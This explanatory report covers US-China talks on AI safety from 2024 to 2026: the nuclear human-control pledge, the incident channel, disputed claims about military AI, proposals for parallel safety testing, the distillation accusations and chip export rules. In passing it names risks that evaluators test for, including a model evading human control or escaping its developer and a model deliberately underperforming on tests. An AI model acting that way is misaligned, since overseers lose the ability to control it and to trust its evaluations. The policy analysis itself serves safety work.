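The first meeting took place in Geneva. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap...*, a White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department, so it seems to have treated the meeting as part of its general relations with Washington.

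In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Each government can keep the promise without the other's help, but neither can check whether the other is keeping it. A government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike would be most tempted to break it, because an automatic system could retaliate without them.

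The promise also allows AI to advise the people who decide. In 1960 Schelling worried that a radar operator might mistake meteors for missiles. If an AI system made a similar mistake and a president acted on it, a human would still have controlled the decision.

The Geneva channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result, while the US at first issued no matching statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May advertised the summit as producing "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry, whereas the Chinese account presented a doctrine, as Liu (2026) notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

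By then trade negotiators were handling most of the two countries' discussions about AI. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of communicating. The analysis predicted that the talks would therefore lean toward trade issues such as export controls.

The first AI talks under Trump took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. The same round also covered tariff cuts and two new councils on trade and investment. China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up work would also take place through the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

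Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Late on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, and China's State Council published almost the same text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. China expected the next exchange "in" November, and the White House expected it "by" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's English text still called it AI.

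Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Neither government has publicly defined such an incident, so they may expect different warnings. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, for example, Beijing might regard this as an ordinary crime and say nothing, and Washington might take the silence for a cover-up. A shared format for incident reports would reduce this risk.

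By mid-November, the governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents had separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Officers might use those communications if an incident involved weapons.

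It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue with China. He could have meant meetings or preparations. Six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. There is no known announcement of a completed round from the following weeks, but the governments could have held one quietly.

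### What the presidents said about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he considered one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

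Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention such an agreement and reports only that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described.

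| Statement | Source | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | Both presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi, Shenzhen, 2026 | Chinese written account | AI that always remains under human control |
| Bessent on Shenzhen | Television interview | Human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes |
| Bessent, same interview | Television interview | Human involvement before any "major military operation" |

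Bessent's two versions are very different. If an officer ordered a large drone attack and the drones chose their own targets, this would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation, but it would probably violate the first. "Involvement" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a thousand targets without time to check them is still involved.

The presidents may have agreed on this in conversation, and China may have preferred not to publish it. Alternatively, Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military commitment. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

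### Who has met and what they have exchanged

Diplomats and White House staff are known to have led these talks in 2024, and finance and trade officials in 2026. Bessent and He have the authority to approve an exchange of safety methods, but engineers would have to carry it out. Neither government has announced a joint technical project. American officials may have described their testing practices privately, but that would be closer to what the Soviets heard about weapon locks in 1963 than to the joint work with Russia.

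Technical specialists have had more contact outside the official talks. Researchers from both countries write papers together and contributed to the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. In October 2026 experts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, discussed practical steps for the new dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Specialists can use these contacts to spread published methods, but they cannot release company or government secrets.

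### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, has proposed "AI safety in parallel", a way for the talks to be useful without trust or binding agreements (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Each government would decide for itself which dangers to test for and which safeguards to require, because this serves its own security whatever the other does. Officials and outside experts from the two countries would then meet to compare notes on new threats, testing methods and safeguards that work.

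Sheehan expects AI to become safer in both countries and each country to get a better idea of what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will probably assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to rush as well.

Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's procedures for regulating AI, though he does not want the United States to copy Chinese censorship. Over four years, China has built a system for registering and testing models and written rules on labeling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. American researchers have more experience testing advanced models for abilities such as finding new pathogens or evading human control.

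The Pentagon's general counsel made a similar argument in 1962, when he said a country could adopt weapon locks without waiting for a treaty. The argument works best when the country that takes a precaution also gets most of the benefit. A model that escapes its developer's control endangers the developer's own country first. But if criminals mostly use a Chinese open-weight model against foreigners, Beijing has less reason of its own to restrict it.

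Sheehan suggests that the United States should probably share a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. This is a sensible rule, but nobody can measure safety or capability that exactly. The decision also depends on the gap between the countries, because a small gain in capability matters more to a rival that is close behind.

Sheehan thinks a conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought about a risk, though he does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says his government takes it "very seriously". For example, an American could ask how Chinese testers would notice a model that deliberately does badly on a test. A tariff negotiator probably could not answer in detail, so the method depends on having specialists at the talks who have run such tests. Sheehan acknowledges that even a good answer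 would not prove that China uses the tests.

Comparing notes could also make the race worse. If the Americans learned that Chinese companies did very little testing, some in Washington would want to share more methods, and others would conclude that the United States had to win quickly. The unofficial nuclear talks had a similar effect when American worries about Chinese missile bases made the Chinese participants more confident in how the bases were arranged. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, but thinks it is a better start than an ambitious treaty that neither government would accept.

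### Agencies without enough expertise or authority

The Asia Society doubts that either government could carry out an ambitious agreement because of what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, power often lies with agencies that cannot test advanced models rather than with the people who can.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience with testing. Five leading companies let it evaluate their models, but only voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence and some technical skill, but few Chinese officials would speak freely to an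 American spy agency. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his department has little experience with AI and his staff for the talks is small.

Many Chinese agencies work on AI policy, including the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the security services and the armed forces. According to the Asia Society, none is clearly responsible for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, it might not know whom to tell.

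A third American body, the National Nuclear Security Administration, could be important for technical talks. It oversees the weapons laboratories, and since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also worked with Anthropic to develop a filter that recognizes dangerous questions on these subjects, and it is sharing the method with other American developers. The Asia Society thinks such dangers may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants terrorists or other states to get help with these weapons. The laboratories also worked with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, although few of those involved are still there.

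Secrecy will limit what American officials can tell Beijing. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If the threshold for concern is secret, officials can hardly explain which results should trigger an alert. Information about AI would then face some of the restrictions that have long applied to information about nuclear weapons.

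The Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its use of generalists from agencies without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. That may have made the channel easier to abandon, but a new president who did not want it could also have dropped one run by engineers, and the laboratory program with Russia ended despite its expertise. Agencies with more technical capacity and authority would help most if both presidents want the dialogue to succeed but their officials cannot agree on the details. That may be true of the incident channel. Two months after the presidents approved it, no staff had been announced.

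### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Some American officials worry that talks could lead to limits on American companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accepts dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Nothing announced so far comes close to global governance, and the September agreement does not limit what either country may build.

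Other critics fear that China will learn too much. Karson Elmgren argued at RAND that many safety methods also make AI more capable, but this concern applies much more to technical exchanges than to a warning channel. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. An official who believes this will want to warn China about incidents without helping its engineers, which is roughly what the governments have agreed to do.

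In July 2026, Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

### Distillation and the espionage accusations of 1999

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so the developer does not need the stronger model's weights or a spy inside the company that built it.

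Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

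The dispute makes some safety methods harder to share. To catch distillation, a company has to look for users who send many systematic questions, and it may use some of the same tools to catch hackers. An American who explained those tools to Chinese specialists could help the accused companies avoid detection.

In 1999, China broke off the laboratory exchanges after the Cox Report accused it of stealing warhead designs. In 2026, Xi came to Washington and agreed to the dialogue despite the distillation accusation. One difference is that copying a commercial product's answers is less serious than stealing classified weapons data. Another is that the Cox Report came from a committee of Congress, which was attacking a program that the Clinton administration had approved. The Trump administration both made the distillation accusation and ran the talks, so it could keep them separate.

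The AI talks also give critics less to attack. American and Chinese weapons scientists had visited each other's laboratories, so opponents could suspect that secrets had leaked there. Distilling a model over the internet doesn't require a meeting between Bessent and He, so it is harder to blame on the talks. But if the two countries began joint technical work, critics could blame that work for the next Chinese advance, whether or not it had contributed.

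When American officials attribute Chinese AI progress to copying, they could also offend the Chinese engineers whose help such work would need. General Qian and his colleagues were similarly hurt that their own public believed they had copied American warheads.

### The chip rule

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centers abroad to run chips they could not import. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI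 model development*, 2026).

Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in relations. The restrictions give China a strong reason to ask for looser controls in return for promises on AI safety, and the same negotiators handle both subjects. Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse any such bargain, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession will take them halfheartedly. The timing of the rule suggests that Washington had not made one by the Shenzhen meeting. In early December Congress was considering even stricter controls.
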